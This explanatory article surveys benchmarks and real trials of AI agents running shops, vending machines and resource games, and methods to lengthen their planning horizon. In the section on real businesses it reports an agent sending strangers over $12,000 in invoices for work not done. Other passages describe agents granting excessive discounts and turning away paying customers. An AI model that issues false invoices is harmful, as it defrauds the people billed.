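GPT 6 Luna comes closer to short-sightedness. It owned a comfortable chair that had cost about CNY 103, and it considered selling other equipment to buy a cheaper model at about CNY 36. It didn't buy the cheaper chairs until more than two months later. In the meantime, Luna's and Sol's shops each received the same requests for 141 comfortable chairs, of which Sol supplied 46 and Luna 16. Luna may have given too little weight to income that would arrive after a sale and a delivery. But when it reviewed its chairs two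 weeks after its first assessment, it didn't mention the earlier plan. Each day began as a new conversation in which the agent had to look up its notes, so it may instead have lost track of the idea.

### Good intentions, poor execution

In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents managed 20 vending machines from one warehouse for 180 days. Each visit to a machine cost CNY 35. Four of the five models made less than the CNY 211,000 made by a rule-based baseline, while GPT-6.1 Sol made CNY 309,000.

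The researchers looked for causes in the agents' records and found several mistakes that have little to do with the weight of the future:

- Kimi K3 planned 49 deliveries to machines after checking only the total number of units in the warehouse. The warehouse had too few of the particular products, so the software rejected all 49.
- In another run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month. One product had sold nothing in that period and had 2,158 units in the warehouse, but the agent bought 80 more.
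- GLM-5.3-Flash asked for more units than the warehouse had, corrected the request, and made the identical mistake five days later.
- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid for a second visit to a machine one day after the first, to add four units. The machine had earned CNY 5.14 in between.

None of these mistakes brought the agent any immediate gain. Shi and colleagues present them as illustrations and don't estimate how common they are.

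Claude Sonnet 5.5 is harder to judge. Its machines were completely empty on 25% of machine-days, even though the warehouse often held suitable products. A visit costs money immediately but brings in sales over the following days, so a one-step planner would make too few visits, as would an agent that had overlooked the empty machines. If its notes on a skipped visit showed that it had considered the visit and found it too expensive, that might settle which explanation is right.

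### Estimating patience and lookahead together

Reading records is slow, and an agent's written reasons aren't always what drove its choice. A statistical model can instead estimate several possible causes from the choices themselves. The Preference-Behavior Model, by Abels and colleagues, combines an agent's preferences with five ways its choices may depart from perfect planning.

The first part describes what the agent values:

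U = { θm · [(1 − θa) · X + θa · Y] − θeq · |X − Y| + θenv · E } / 10

X is the agent's own money, Y is its partner's, and E is an environmental outcome. θm is the weight on money, θa is the partner's share of that weight, θeq is the weight on inequality, and θenv is the weight on the environment. Dividing by 10 only sets the scale.

Let ΔU be the change in U during one round. The model values an action a in state s in two ways, by full planning and by one-step planning:

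Q_full(s, a) = E[ ΔU + δ · max over a′ of Q_full(s′, a′) ]

Q_one(s, a) = E[ ΔU ]

In these two formulas, E[ ] is an average over chance. The first is the Bellman equation from the opening section, and the second drops everything after the current round. Each method then gives a probability for every action:

p(a) is proportional to exp( β · Q(s, a) + b · R )

Here β isn't a discount factor. It measures how reliably the agent picks the action with the higher value. R is 1 if the action repeats the previous one and 0 otherwise, and b is the tendency to repeat. The last step mixes the two methods:

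P(a) = (1 − ε) · [ (1 − ω) · p_full(a) + ω · p_one(a) ] + ε / n

The agent plans one step ahead with probability ω, and with probability ε it picks at random from all n actions.

Discounting and one-step planning can produce different harvest patterns if an agent faces the same situation many times. For example, a lone harvester might face a full pool of 100 units, with a stock that doubles each round. If it has no other fault, it takes 50 every time when δ is 0.9 and 100 every time when δ is 0.3. If δ is 0.9 and ω is 0.2, it takes 50 with probability 0.8 and 100 with probability 0.2. Its harvests average 60, though it never takes that amount. Over a 12-round run, it would have a 9% chance (0.8 to the power of 11) of reaching the last round without emptying the pool.

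#### The three games

Abels and colleagues applied the model to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played one to five rounds with a scripted partner, and the prompt included the partner's rule. In every round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

In the public goods game, each player chooses how much to contribute. Each token contributed returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their contributions fall short of a threshold. In the common-pool game, each player chooses how much effort to put into harvesting a shared stock. More total effort lowers the return on each unit of effort, and the stock collapses permanently if it falls too low.

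The researchers used 500 scenarios per game and repeated 100 of them ten times, which provides the repeated choices needed for the estimates. They also wrote 24 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment, and included a control condition without a persona.

For the control condition, they compared preferences estimated from the games with preferences from 15 choice tests, ten established and five they designed themselves. In the tests, all three models valued their partner's money about as much as their own and gave the environment a high weight. In the games, all three gave their partner's money a weight close to zero. They also gave the environment less weight in every game than in the tests, and close to none in the common-pool game.

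This gap also affected the models' earnings. In the last round of each game, the models took more than estimates from the tests predicted. Nothing follows the last round, so poor planning can't explain the difference. The tests covered sharing and the environment, not waiting for money, so they are only indirect evidence that a patient answer on a questionnaire may not carry over to a resource game.

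#### What the estimates can and can't separate

The researchers fitted the model to three quarters of the scenarios and tested how well it predicted choices in the rest. In every game and on all six measures, it predicted better than a version that fixed the preferences at what the persona prescribed and estimated only the other parameters. The measures included how accurately each version predicted single choices and their probabilities. The full model also did better than a version that estimated preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning. Estimates from one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the agent followed its persona perfectly.

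The better predictions don't show that these models are short-sighted, because the version with perfect planning leaves out discounting, one-step planning, repetition and random error all together. Much of the improvement could come from allowing for random error. The published results focus on preferences and don't rank the three models by δ or ω.

The games also offer limited evidence about foresight. In the public goods game, little carries over to the next round if the partner always does the same thing. In one version of the common-pool game, a player's earnings don't depend on the stock, so a player who cares only about money has no reason to protect it unless the partner will react. A low contribution may come from indifference to the partner, a low δ or one-step planning, and Abels and colleagues warn that joint estimation doesn't guarantee separating these uniquely.

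### What a harvest of 60 means

The pool with one harvester allows a cleaner diagnosis because the tester can set the growth rate, the horizon and the score. Suppose the tester states in the prompt that the score is the plain total of all harvests. The pool is full at 100 units, and the stock left after each harvest grows by a factor g, up to that limit.

By the same reasoning as for the doubling fish, leaving a unit in the pool pays if

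δ > 1/g

If δ is above 1/g, leaving one unit is worthwhile, and so is leaving more, until just enough remains to refill the pool. The harvester should therefore leave 100/g and take 100 · (1 − 1/g). If δ is below 1/g, it should take everything. When g is 2, the right harvest is 50 for any δ above one half and 100 for any δ below it.

A first harvest of 60 fits neither case. (At exactly one half, every harvest from 50 to 100 has the same value, but an agent is unlikely to have exactly that discount factor.) There are several other explanations:

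- The 60 is an average of harvests of 50 and 100, as with the agent that sometimes plans only one step. Looking at the individual runs would reveal this.
- The agent has the growth rate wrong. If the stock grew by a factor of 2.5, leaving 40 would refill the pool, and 60 would be the right harvest for a patient planner. The tester can ask how many units there will be after a harvest of 60. The correct answer is 80.
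- The agent doesn't value every unit equally. With two rounds left, if the value of a harvest is its logarithm, 60 is the best choice at a δ of two thirds. This is why the prompt should say that only the total counts.
- The agent follows a rule of thumb, such as taking a bit more than half.

The tester can narrow down δ by changing g. The table shows the first harvest from a full pool for four kinds of agent, and what each would take in the last round:

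| Agent | g = 4 | g = 2 | g = 1.25 | g = 1.1 | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient planner, δ = 1 | 75 | 50 | 20 | 9 | 100 |
| Impatient planner, δ = 0.7 | 75 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One-step planner | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule of taking half | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If an agent leaves half the stock at g = 2 and nothing at g = 1.25, its δ is between 0.5 and 0.8. Adding a test at g = 1.5, where the threshold is 0.67, would narrow this range. Three of the four agents take 50 at g = 2, so this growth rate alone is a poor test of patience. A good result at g = 2 also doesn't prove that the agent looked ahead.

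Answers to money questions give a rough idea of what to expect. The least patient model in *EconEvals* has a monthly δ of about 0.98. If it were equally patient about the pool, and there were one round a month, it should leave some stock whenever g is above about 1.02.

### Controls

A few additions to the test can separate the remaining causes. The first is to ask the agent, in a separate conversation, for the largest harvest that would let the pool refill. If an agent answers 50 but then takes 100, it can do the arithmetic. Asking during the run would give the agent a hint and could change its next choice.

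The tester can then tell the agent the consequences of each action, such as "if you take 100, there will be 0 units next round". If the agent changes its choice, this suggests shallow lookahead rather than impatience, as in Zhang's time-travel test. It is better to start with the next round's stock, because giving the totals for the whole run would turn the task into a questionnaire.

Varying the number of rounds left shows whether an agent is following a rule of thumb instead of planning. A good planner empties the pool only in the last round, while an agent that always takes half leaves 50 units behind in that round. The prompt should state the current round each time. Otherwise, an agent that empties the pool early may have been wrong about which round was last, like the Qwen3.7-Max agent that got the last day wrong.

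The agent should first manage the pool alone, then with other agents. If it takes 50 when alone but helps to empty the pool in a group, the likely cause is what it expects the others to do or a failure to agree on shares.

To test for memory problems, the tester can copy the situation from the middle of a run into a new conversation. In the pool, the tester needs to copy only the current stock and the number of rounds left, because nothing else matters for the decision. An agent that harvests well in the new conversation but badly in the original has a problem with its record, and may be copying its own earlier actions or relying on a false note.

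Firm simulators allow similar checks. For 40 dates in each run of OutfitterBench, Huang and colleagues took the shop's exact state and slightly raised the limit on how much of one product walk-in customers could rent. On 31% of the dates for GPT 6 Luna and 12.5% for GPT 6.1 Sol, they found a change that would have earned more without endangering a booking. In one case, Luna had reserved a sleeping pad for a booking 12 days away, although a walk-in customer could have rented it and returned it a week before the booking began. Luna gave up immediate income to protect a later booking that was in no danger, which is the opposite of short-sightedness.

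## Ways to lengthen an agent's view

An agent may neglect later periods because nobody told it that they count, because it gives them too little weight, or because it never predicts what will happen in them. It may also predict this correctly but ignore the prediction when it acts. These faults need different remedies, and the easiest is to add a sentence to the prompt.

### State the horizon and the objective

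In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) varied the objective they gave agents running on Gemini Pro. In one game, two agents bid for shares of a resource. The whole resource is worth 2 to either agent, and each pays its bid and gets a share in proportion to it.

If both agents bid 0.5, each gets half the resource and makes a profit of 0.50, and neither can do better in that round by changing only its own bid. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but makes a profit of 0.90. The low bids are hard to sustain because an agent facing a bid of 0.1 earns most in that round by bidding about 0.35, for a profit of 1.21.

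When one prompt told the agents to maximise their utility "for THIS round only" and ignore future rounds, they settled on the bids that are best for a single round. Another prompt asked for the highest total over all rounds. The agents then recognised that the game was repeated, but they changed their moves slowly, and their behaviour depended on their first moves. They reached low bids only when the prompt also explained that both agents would gain by bidding less, and suggested how to signal this and how to punish a high bid.

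The agents with the first prompt were following it. A shop owner who tells an agent to maximise this week's profit has set its discount factor to 0, and should expect that the shelves may be empty next week. (An owner may also want a short horizon for safety reasons, which the next section covers.) Leaving the horizon out of the prompt doesn't solve the problem either. When Yao and colleagues did so, the agents seemed to switch at random between single-round and long-term play, some models more than others. The agents that drained the shared energy reserve weren't told how long their run would last, so a clearer prompt might have changed that result too.

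Telling an agent which round is last changes how it plays near the end. In a second game, where two firms earn more if both limit their quantities, an agent held its quantity at 3.75, raised it to 4.5 in round 9 and chose 5.25, its most profitable choice for that round alone, in the final round. This is correct play, but if the business continues after the last round, the prompt should include the value of the remaining stock and cash.

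Prompting takes almost no effort, but the evidence for it is limited. Yao and colleagues mostly describe examples and don't report how often each pattern occurred. In their games, only the other agents' reactions carry over from one round to the next, so the results can't show whether the same prompts would lead agents to protect a stock of fish.

### Put more weight on later consequences

An agent that knows the horizon may still give it little weight. In *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this with a psychological questionnaire that measures how much people consider the future. Five of its statements describe a far-sighted person and seven describe a short-sighted one.

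The researchers' first method puts the five far-sighted statements into the prompt as the agent's character. One says the agent is willing to sacrifice immediate happiness or well-being for future outcomes. The second method changes the model's internal activations. The researchers ran the model on far-sighted and short-sighted statements, extracted the main pattern in the activations that separated the two, and added this pattern to layers 20 to 60 while the model chose its action. A coefficient sets how strongly the pattern is added. Neither method retrains the model, and each needs only one model call per decision.

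They tested both on two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, in a game with two players and two groups of apple trees. Each group holds up to five apples. At every step, the chance that a new apple grows in a group equals the share of its apples remaining, so the chance is 80% with four left and 20% with one left. The game lasts 50 steps but ends early if all the apples are gone.

Agents told only to earn as much as possible soon stripped the trees. Agents with the short-sighted statements were even greedier. Agents with the far-sighted statements waited or moved to the other trees when apples ran low, so the apples lasted longer and the two players collected more in total.

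The statements don't mention apples or growth rates, so the agents must have been able to work out some of the consequences already. But they also had guidance on playing the game, including advice to avoid uncoordinated actions that could do irreversible damage. Adding this guidance to the far-sighted statements raised the pair's reward by 31 points with Llama and 44 with Qwen, or about six and nine apples, so a far-sighted character seems to need practical advice to be of much use. The same guidance changed the reward for purely self-interested agents by +8 with Llama and −1 with Qwen.

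The researchers also ran five agents on Llama 3 70B in scenarios similar to GovSim's lake, pasture and river. Agents of both far-sighted kinds kept the resource going longer and harvested more than self-interested ones. The wording of the statements used to find the internal pattern mattered a great deal:

| Scenario | Rounds survived, full questionnaire | Rounds survived, simple statements | Total harvest, full questionnaire | Total harvest, simple statements |
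|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 7 | 4 | 289 | 123 |
| Pasture | 9 | 2 | 368 | 111 |
| River | 10 | 2 | 302 | 108 |

The simple version used only two statements about preferring long-term or short-term benefits, so asking an agent in general terms to be patient may have little effect.

These methods can also make an agent too cautious. In the apple game, strengthening the pattern beyond a certain point made the apples last longer but lowered the reward, because agents left apples on the trees when it was safe to pick them. At still higher strengths, the agents produced text unrelated to the game. The agents in the river result may also have been too cautious, though to a lesser degree. If the rules match GovSim's, a healthy resource can supply 50 units a round, but these agents took about 30. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that considering the future and making good strategic decisions are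 separate abilities.

### Simulate the future before acting

A change of character doesn't help an agent that can't work out where its actions lead. For this fault, *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, which argues that step-by-step reasoning is greedy, proposes a search method called FLARE (Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation). Before each action, it does the following:

1. A language model proposes a limited number of possible actions.
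2. The software simulates what could follow, three steps deep by default. It spends more simulations on actions that have led to good results, with a bonus for those it has tried less, much like the UCB method for bandits.
3. A language model compares the simulated futures and gives each a score.
4. The software passes each score back to every action on the path, so the value of a first action depends on all the simulated futures that began with it.
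5. The agent takes the first action with the highest value, sees what actually happens and starts again.

In the knowledge-graph test from the section on lookahead, FLARE raised average accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions from 59.8% with the single-step rule to 71.8%. The gains on WebQSP and GrailQA were just as large. The small Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with the single-step rule in five of six comparisons, by up to 10.6 percentage points, and came within 0.1 points in the sixth. GPT-4o also improved with FLARE and stayed ahead of the small model when both used it, so search only partly made up for a weaker model.

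The extra simulations take time and money. In one comparison, FLARE reached 74.9% accuracy with about 21,000 tokens, but needed 61,000 to do as well without the limit on proposed actions. The limit also risks missing good actions, because FLARE never simulates an action that the model doesn't propose.

Most of FLARE's remaining errors came from too little exploration, looping, or stopping before it found an answer. The test also favoured FLARE because the software had an exact map of the links, while a shop has no such map of its customers. In this setting, a language model also evaluated the simulated futures, and it could overrate one that merely looks promising. Where the goal is money, adding up the simulated profits would be safer.

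A wrong model of the world does less damage if the agent replans after every step. Suppose a lone harvester believes that the fish in a full lake multiply by 2.5 each month, when they only double. It plans to take 60 a month and leave 40. If it follows this plan without checking the stock, it empties the lake and collects 160, as in the first section. If it replans each month from the actual stock, even with the same wrong belief about growth, it again leaves 40, which grow to 80, so it can take 40 a month from then on. It ends the year with 540, compared with the best possible 650.

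Forecast errors compound, so looking further ahead does not always help. If each simulated step is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a three-step forecast is entirely right 73% of the time and a 12-step forecast 28%. Limiting the forecast to three steps reduces this error, but the agent then misses rewards that take longer to arrive.

Chen and colleagues report that the strongest agents in CEO-Bench wrote their own code to predict customer losses and future cash under different scenarios. Such code does the arithmetic reliably, but its assumptions can still be wrong. In EnterpriseArena, GPT-5.4 stopped treating money as a concern after such a forecast.

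### Leave the calculation to a formula

For well-understood problems, operations research already has formulas that take enough of the future into account. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how best to combine these formulas with language models. Its benchmark, InventoryBench, has 1,320 ordering problems, 600 with real sales data from the clothing chain H&M and 720 with artificial demand.

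The formula estimates the average and spread of demand from past sales. It sets a stock target that covers the delivery time and reflects the costs of having too much or too little, then subtracts goods already on the way. Subtracting them avoids the double ordering seen in the Beer Distribution Game. But the formula assumes that demand follows a stable pattern and that every order arrives on time.

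The score is profit as a share of what a seller would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over, with losses counted as 0. These are the results with Gemini 3 Flash:

| Who decides | All problems | Fixed delivery time, H&M demand | Fixed delivery time, artificial demand | Random delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.486 | 0.677 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.488 | 0.630 | 0.353 |
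| Model forecasts, formula orders | 0.501 | 0.537 | 0.709 | 0.218 |
| Formula recommends, model orders | 0.538 | 0.525 | 0.689 | 0.385 |

When delivery times were fixed, it worked best for the model to forecast demand and the formula to set the order. The model could recognise trends and use facts such as swimwear selling in summer. When demand varied only by chance, the formula did better alone, because the model sometimes mistook random variation for a shift. When delivery times were random, a quarter of orders never arrived. The formula kept counting these lost goods as on their way, so the model had to make the final decision.

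The model alone also held too much stock. It had goods left over in 74% of periods when a lost sale cost as much as storing an unsold unit for one period, and in 76% when a lost sale cost 19 times as much, so it hardly took the costs into account. For the formula, that share rose from 47% to 60%. Telling the model to think more about future shortages could make this hoarding worse.

Baek and colleagues then had 69 people in a classroom play three of the problems with H&M data. People who saw only the formula's recommendation scored 0.466. Those who also saw the model's recommendation and reasons scored 0.534, more than the 0.482 for the model and formula without a person. People helped partly by noticing lost orders that the model had missed. When they could only give the model general guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464. Three problems are limited evidence for how to run a warehouse,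 but the result favours having a person approve each order over occasional supervision.

### Solve recurring decisions once

Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, take more of the decision away from the model. They observe that an agent doing a routine job meets the same situations over and over, but works out each decision afresh. Their method, a Bellman language model, solves these decisions in advance:

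1. Software reads past records and reduces each situation to the few facts that matter for the decision.
2. It counts how often each action led to each outcome, and the owner sets a cost for every action and outcome.
3. A standard algorithm solves the Bellman equation and finds the action with the lowest expected total cost in each state.
4. During the job, the software takes that action whenever it recognises the state. The language model handles everything else.

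On InventoryBench, the solved policy scored 0.625 without a language model, compared with 0.538 for the best published method. On 60 random problems, it scored 0.598, while Claude Opus 5.5 with the formula's recommendations scored 0.560. About half of the policy's advantage over the original formula came from better estimates of demand and delivery times, and the rest came from better decisions based on those estimates. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because Vatsa and Eiers could see results on the whole benchmark while they developed it.

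A simulated programming job provided direct evidence that models can have the right information and still decide badly. A model estimated the chances of various outcomes, and a solver used these estimates to compute a policy. That policy took 29.9 minutes per task, the same as one computed from the true chances. Models that chose each step themselves took 32.2 to 33.0 minutes.

Having software carry out the solved policy worked better than describing it to the model. In a telephone-support test with 114 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B alone solved 31. It solved 69 when its prompt included the solved order of checks, and 99 when the prompt also included the exact messages to send. When software carried out the policy, it and the model together solved 102, with about a quarter of the model calls. The test provides little evidence about foresight, since even a random order of checks led to 97 solved tasks.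 Most of the gain came from making every check and not giving up early, so the method mainly corrected the model's failure to act on what it knew.

A solver can also deal with settling too early if it treats uncertainty as part of the state. When an automated software test fails, for example, running it again costs money but helps show whether the fault is real. Vatsa and Eiers compared policies on 169 such failures. Acting as if the most likely explanation were certain cost $32.79 per failure. A method that assumed all uncertainty would vanish after one step cost $16.49, and one that planned for what it might learn cost $14.16. A simple rule, to run the test once more and then ask a person, cost $13.23. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, but the result is a reason to try a simple rule before building a solver. Simple rules have also beaten most models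 in several of the firm simulators, including OutfitterBench.

A solver can fail if its states leave out something important. Vatsa and Eiers prove a limit on the loss. Suppose that for any action, the best possible cost of finishing the job differs by at most ε between two situations that share a state. With correct estimates of those costs, the policy's extra cost is then at most

2ε · (expected number of decisions)

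With ε at $1 and 100 decisions, the limit is $200. It doesn't cover wrong estimates, and a policy built from last year's records may be wrong for this year's market.

The method also needs a job with a listable set of actions and situations that recur. When a model was fixing faults in a software library, the controller could decide only 15% to 22% of the model's turns, because most of the work was writing new code. Building the controller also costs money. In the support test, it cut the cost of using Opus from $0.49 to about $0.01 per conversation, so a controller that cost $1,000 to build would pay for itself after about 2,100 conversations.

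### Train on long-run results

Unlike these remedies, training changes the model itself. It can reward the model for the result of a whole run, so that the model learns which early decisions improve that result. The main question is whether what it learns carries over to tasks outside its training.

In *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), an agent runs an online clothes shop, usually for 30 to 45 simulated days. The score depends mainly on growth in the shop's net assets and partly on prompt deliveries, returns and attendance. After training on five tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's average score on separate tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.373.

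That is a large improvement from a very low start. A script that attends every period but does nothing scores 0.100, and one that ships every order but makes no other decisions scores 0.463. The trained model may therefore have learned to do more of the shop's routine work without looking any further ahead. The benchmark's tasks also use the same shop, products and history, so the result shows transfer to new events but not to a new business.

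Bansal and colleagues tested a new business, a simulated produce wholesaler whose customers cut their orders weeks after receiving too little. The agent can prevent this by promising to cover any shortfall with emergency purchases, at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. In 323 runs where customers reacted this way, leading models connected falling orders with their own short deliveries 69 times. They protected all their customers within three days of making the connection only 12 times.

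Training a model to copy successful agents failed. Researchers trained an older model, Qwen3.6-35B, on 65,235 actions from profitable runs, then let it take over 24 runs on day 60. It broke down in 17 of them, mostly because of formatting and tool errors, and never beat the original agent.

Qwen3.8-27B then trained by continuing old runs with its own decisions. The software restored a business to a morning between day 60 and day 85, and the model played on to the end of day 89 four times from the same point. A continuation earned a reward only if it finished with more profit than the original run. Since everything before the restored morning was identical, any difference in profit came from the later decisions.

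The researchers tested the trained and untrained models on a business that neither had seen, with the same instructions and 12 runs each. The trained model's more consistent conduct carried over to the new business. It reversed its decision about protecting customers once per run on average, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained model. It lost more than $10,000 in one run, while the untrained model did so in three. Its average loss was $4,495, compared with $5,984 for the untrained model. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be due to chance.

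Consistency also cost the trained model money. It spent $11,868 per run on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, and this left it short of cash. For about 90% of that spending, suppliers had been offering wholesale goods it could have bought on credit. It held less than a day's stock on average, although deliveries took 1.3 days. In runs where customers didn't react to shortfalls, it still spent money protecting them and lost $3,557, while Astra made $5,218.

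Bansal and colleagues suspect that one of their instructions, which limited stock to what the shop could sell before it had to cut prices, contributed to the model's short-sightedness. The training may have contributed as well. Every continuation began on day 60 or later, so the model never earned a reward for building up stock in the first two months. The researchers suggest starting some continuations between days 12 and 59.

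## Whether to give agents long-term responsibilities

The case against letting an agent run a shop or a forest for years rests on four premises:

1. Agents often choose short-sightedly in tests.
2. The tests resemble the job.
3. No arrangement around the agent makes up for this fault.
4. The harm appears late, or nobody can undo it.

If all four premises are true, the owner will probably lose something valuable before noticing a problem. The argument depends on every one of them. For example, if the harm showed within days and was easy to repair, the owner could let the agent try.

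### How far to trust the tests

Agents were clearly short-sighted in some tests. In one, the king emptied a pool of money even though waiting would have paid more whatever the others did. Many other failures came from forgotten rules, bad forecasts or inactivity. For an owner, the cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because empty shelves lose the same sales whatever the fault.

A better objection is that test results go out of date quickly. In Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Astra finished with about 60% more money than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The gap is more than four times the margin of error Andon Labs gives for either model. But Claude Opus 5 finished only $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, with margins of error of about $2,100 and $1,200, so a new generation doesn't always bring a measurable gain. A higher balance may also come from better haggling rather than from planning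 further ahead.

These averages come from five runs per model, which is too few to justify either confidence or alarm. An agent that fails 45% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in all five runs, and an agent that fails 55% of the time has the same chance of failing all five.

The alternative to an agent is usually a human manager, and people are short-sighted too. Like agents, players of the Beer Distribution Game give too little weight to goods on order, and in FM-Bench the club boards permanently fired four of six first-time human players. Skilled people still do much better than agents in some tests. Finance professionals kept their firm alive in every run of EnterpriseArena, while most model runs ended in bankruptcy. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in Vending-Bench 2, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance, but that figure is not a person's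 result. For an owner, the fair comparison is between the agent and the manager they could actually hire, taking that manager's wage into account.

### Fifteen real businesses for 77 hours

Results from agents that have handled real money are better evidence of whether the tests resemble the job. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, three models each started five businesses and competed to make the most profit.

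Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the rules. Each business began with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and a browser. The agents could not approach strangers to sell to them. They had to deliver within 24 hours, give refunds easily and offer something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money:

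| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

The losses don't include the cost of running the models, so the true losses were larger. All 15 did worse than a business that spent nothing and sold nothing would have.

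GPT-6.2 Astra came closest to that, spending only $65 per business on advertising. Andon Labs said Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that the company attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Astra also turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. This was a clear mistake because it lost immediate revenue and gained nothing later.

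A test this short penalises investment. Suppose a business spends $300 on a website and advertising in its first three days and then earns $20 a day after costs. It breaks even on day 18 and is almost $7,000 ahead after a year, but at 77 hours it would rank below every one of Astra's businesses. The score leaves out the value of the website, satisfied customers and what the agent has learned about its market, so the ranking can't show which model weighs the future best.

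The test does show whether an agent can find customers at a reasonable cost. Claude Fable 5.2's revenue and losses imply that its five businesses spent about $1,711 to make 11 sales, or $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. A longer run would help only if much of the spending was one-off or customers became easier to win. Faisal reports that 1.7% of clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue, still slightly less than Fable spent, so the short window explains only part of the loss.

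Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar test over 72 hours. Seven agents each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue, and almost all chose to sleep for most of the time. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it had not done. This is not clear evidence of short-sightedness, because the instruction mentioned only money and the test ended after three days. A firm that sends false invoices soon loses its reputation, but reputation had no value in the test. False invoices would be wrong over any time horizon, and an owner should forbid them instead of relying on the agent to foresee the damage.

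### Shops that ran for longer

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment they called Project Vend. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

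The shop lost money. Some of the agent's decisions traded later income for immediate sales. Customers talked it into issuing many discount codes, which pleased them at the time but reduced what the shop could charge later. It also let other people use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

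Other losses don't fit short-sightedness, because the agent gave up money almost immediately. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests, which would also explain the discounts.

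Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the experiment's second phase, is evidence that some arrangements help agents handle long-term responsibilities. Anthropic switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, added a customer database and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, and required the agent to check prices and delivery times before answering requests for new products. The agent's prices rose, its promised delivery times became longer, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the compulsory procedures among the most effective changes. However, the models, tools and instructions all changed during the same period, and employees had begun to tire of asking for bargains, so the improvement has no single clear cause.

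A second agent in the role of chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A store credit also pleases a customer now by giving up later income. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic notes that it shared many of the same blind spots.

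By August 2025, agents managed seven vending machines at AI and related companies, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). A year after the first machine opened, co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Petersson has a stake in the technology and gave no profit figures, but his remark fits the improvement that Anthropic measured.

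Agents have done worse with larger businesses. In San Francisco, an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, manages a shop named Andon Market. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who visited after five months and found odd stock, no other customers, and revenue far below the cost of running the model. Luna had $60,000 left of the $100,000 it started with. A new shop may reasonably spend heavily at first, so that decline alone doesn't show short-sightedness. Selling things that few people want hurts a shop in the short term as well as the long term.

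Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. Looking a day or two ahead would have let it combine them. But Mona also overstocked for the future, buying 6,000 napkins, and it bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days in November 2026.

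Agents in the real shops made stock errors and forgot plans, as they did in the simulated ones. The real shops also had difficulties that most simulators leave out, such as customers who push for favours and goods that the kitchen can't cook. Good results in a simulator may therefore overstate how well an agent would run a real business. Poor results may matter less than they seem if people nearby can correct mistakes, as they did in Project Vend.

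### Limiting the cost of a bad decision

Whether harm comes late or lasts depends on the decision, and most jobs contain decisions of several kinds. An owner can therefore hand over some of them and keep others:

| Decision | Can the owner undo it? | When does the effect show? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price of a drink | Yes, the next day | Within days | The agent |
| A weekly stock order | Partly, by selling the goods cheaply | Within weeks | The agent, up to a spending limit |
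| Postponing maintenance | Only at a higher cost | After months | The agent, if someone else inspects the equipment |
| A lease, a long contract or a dismissal | Rarely | After months or years | A person |

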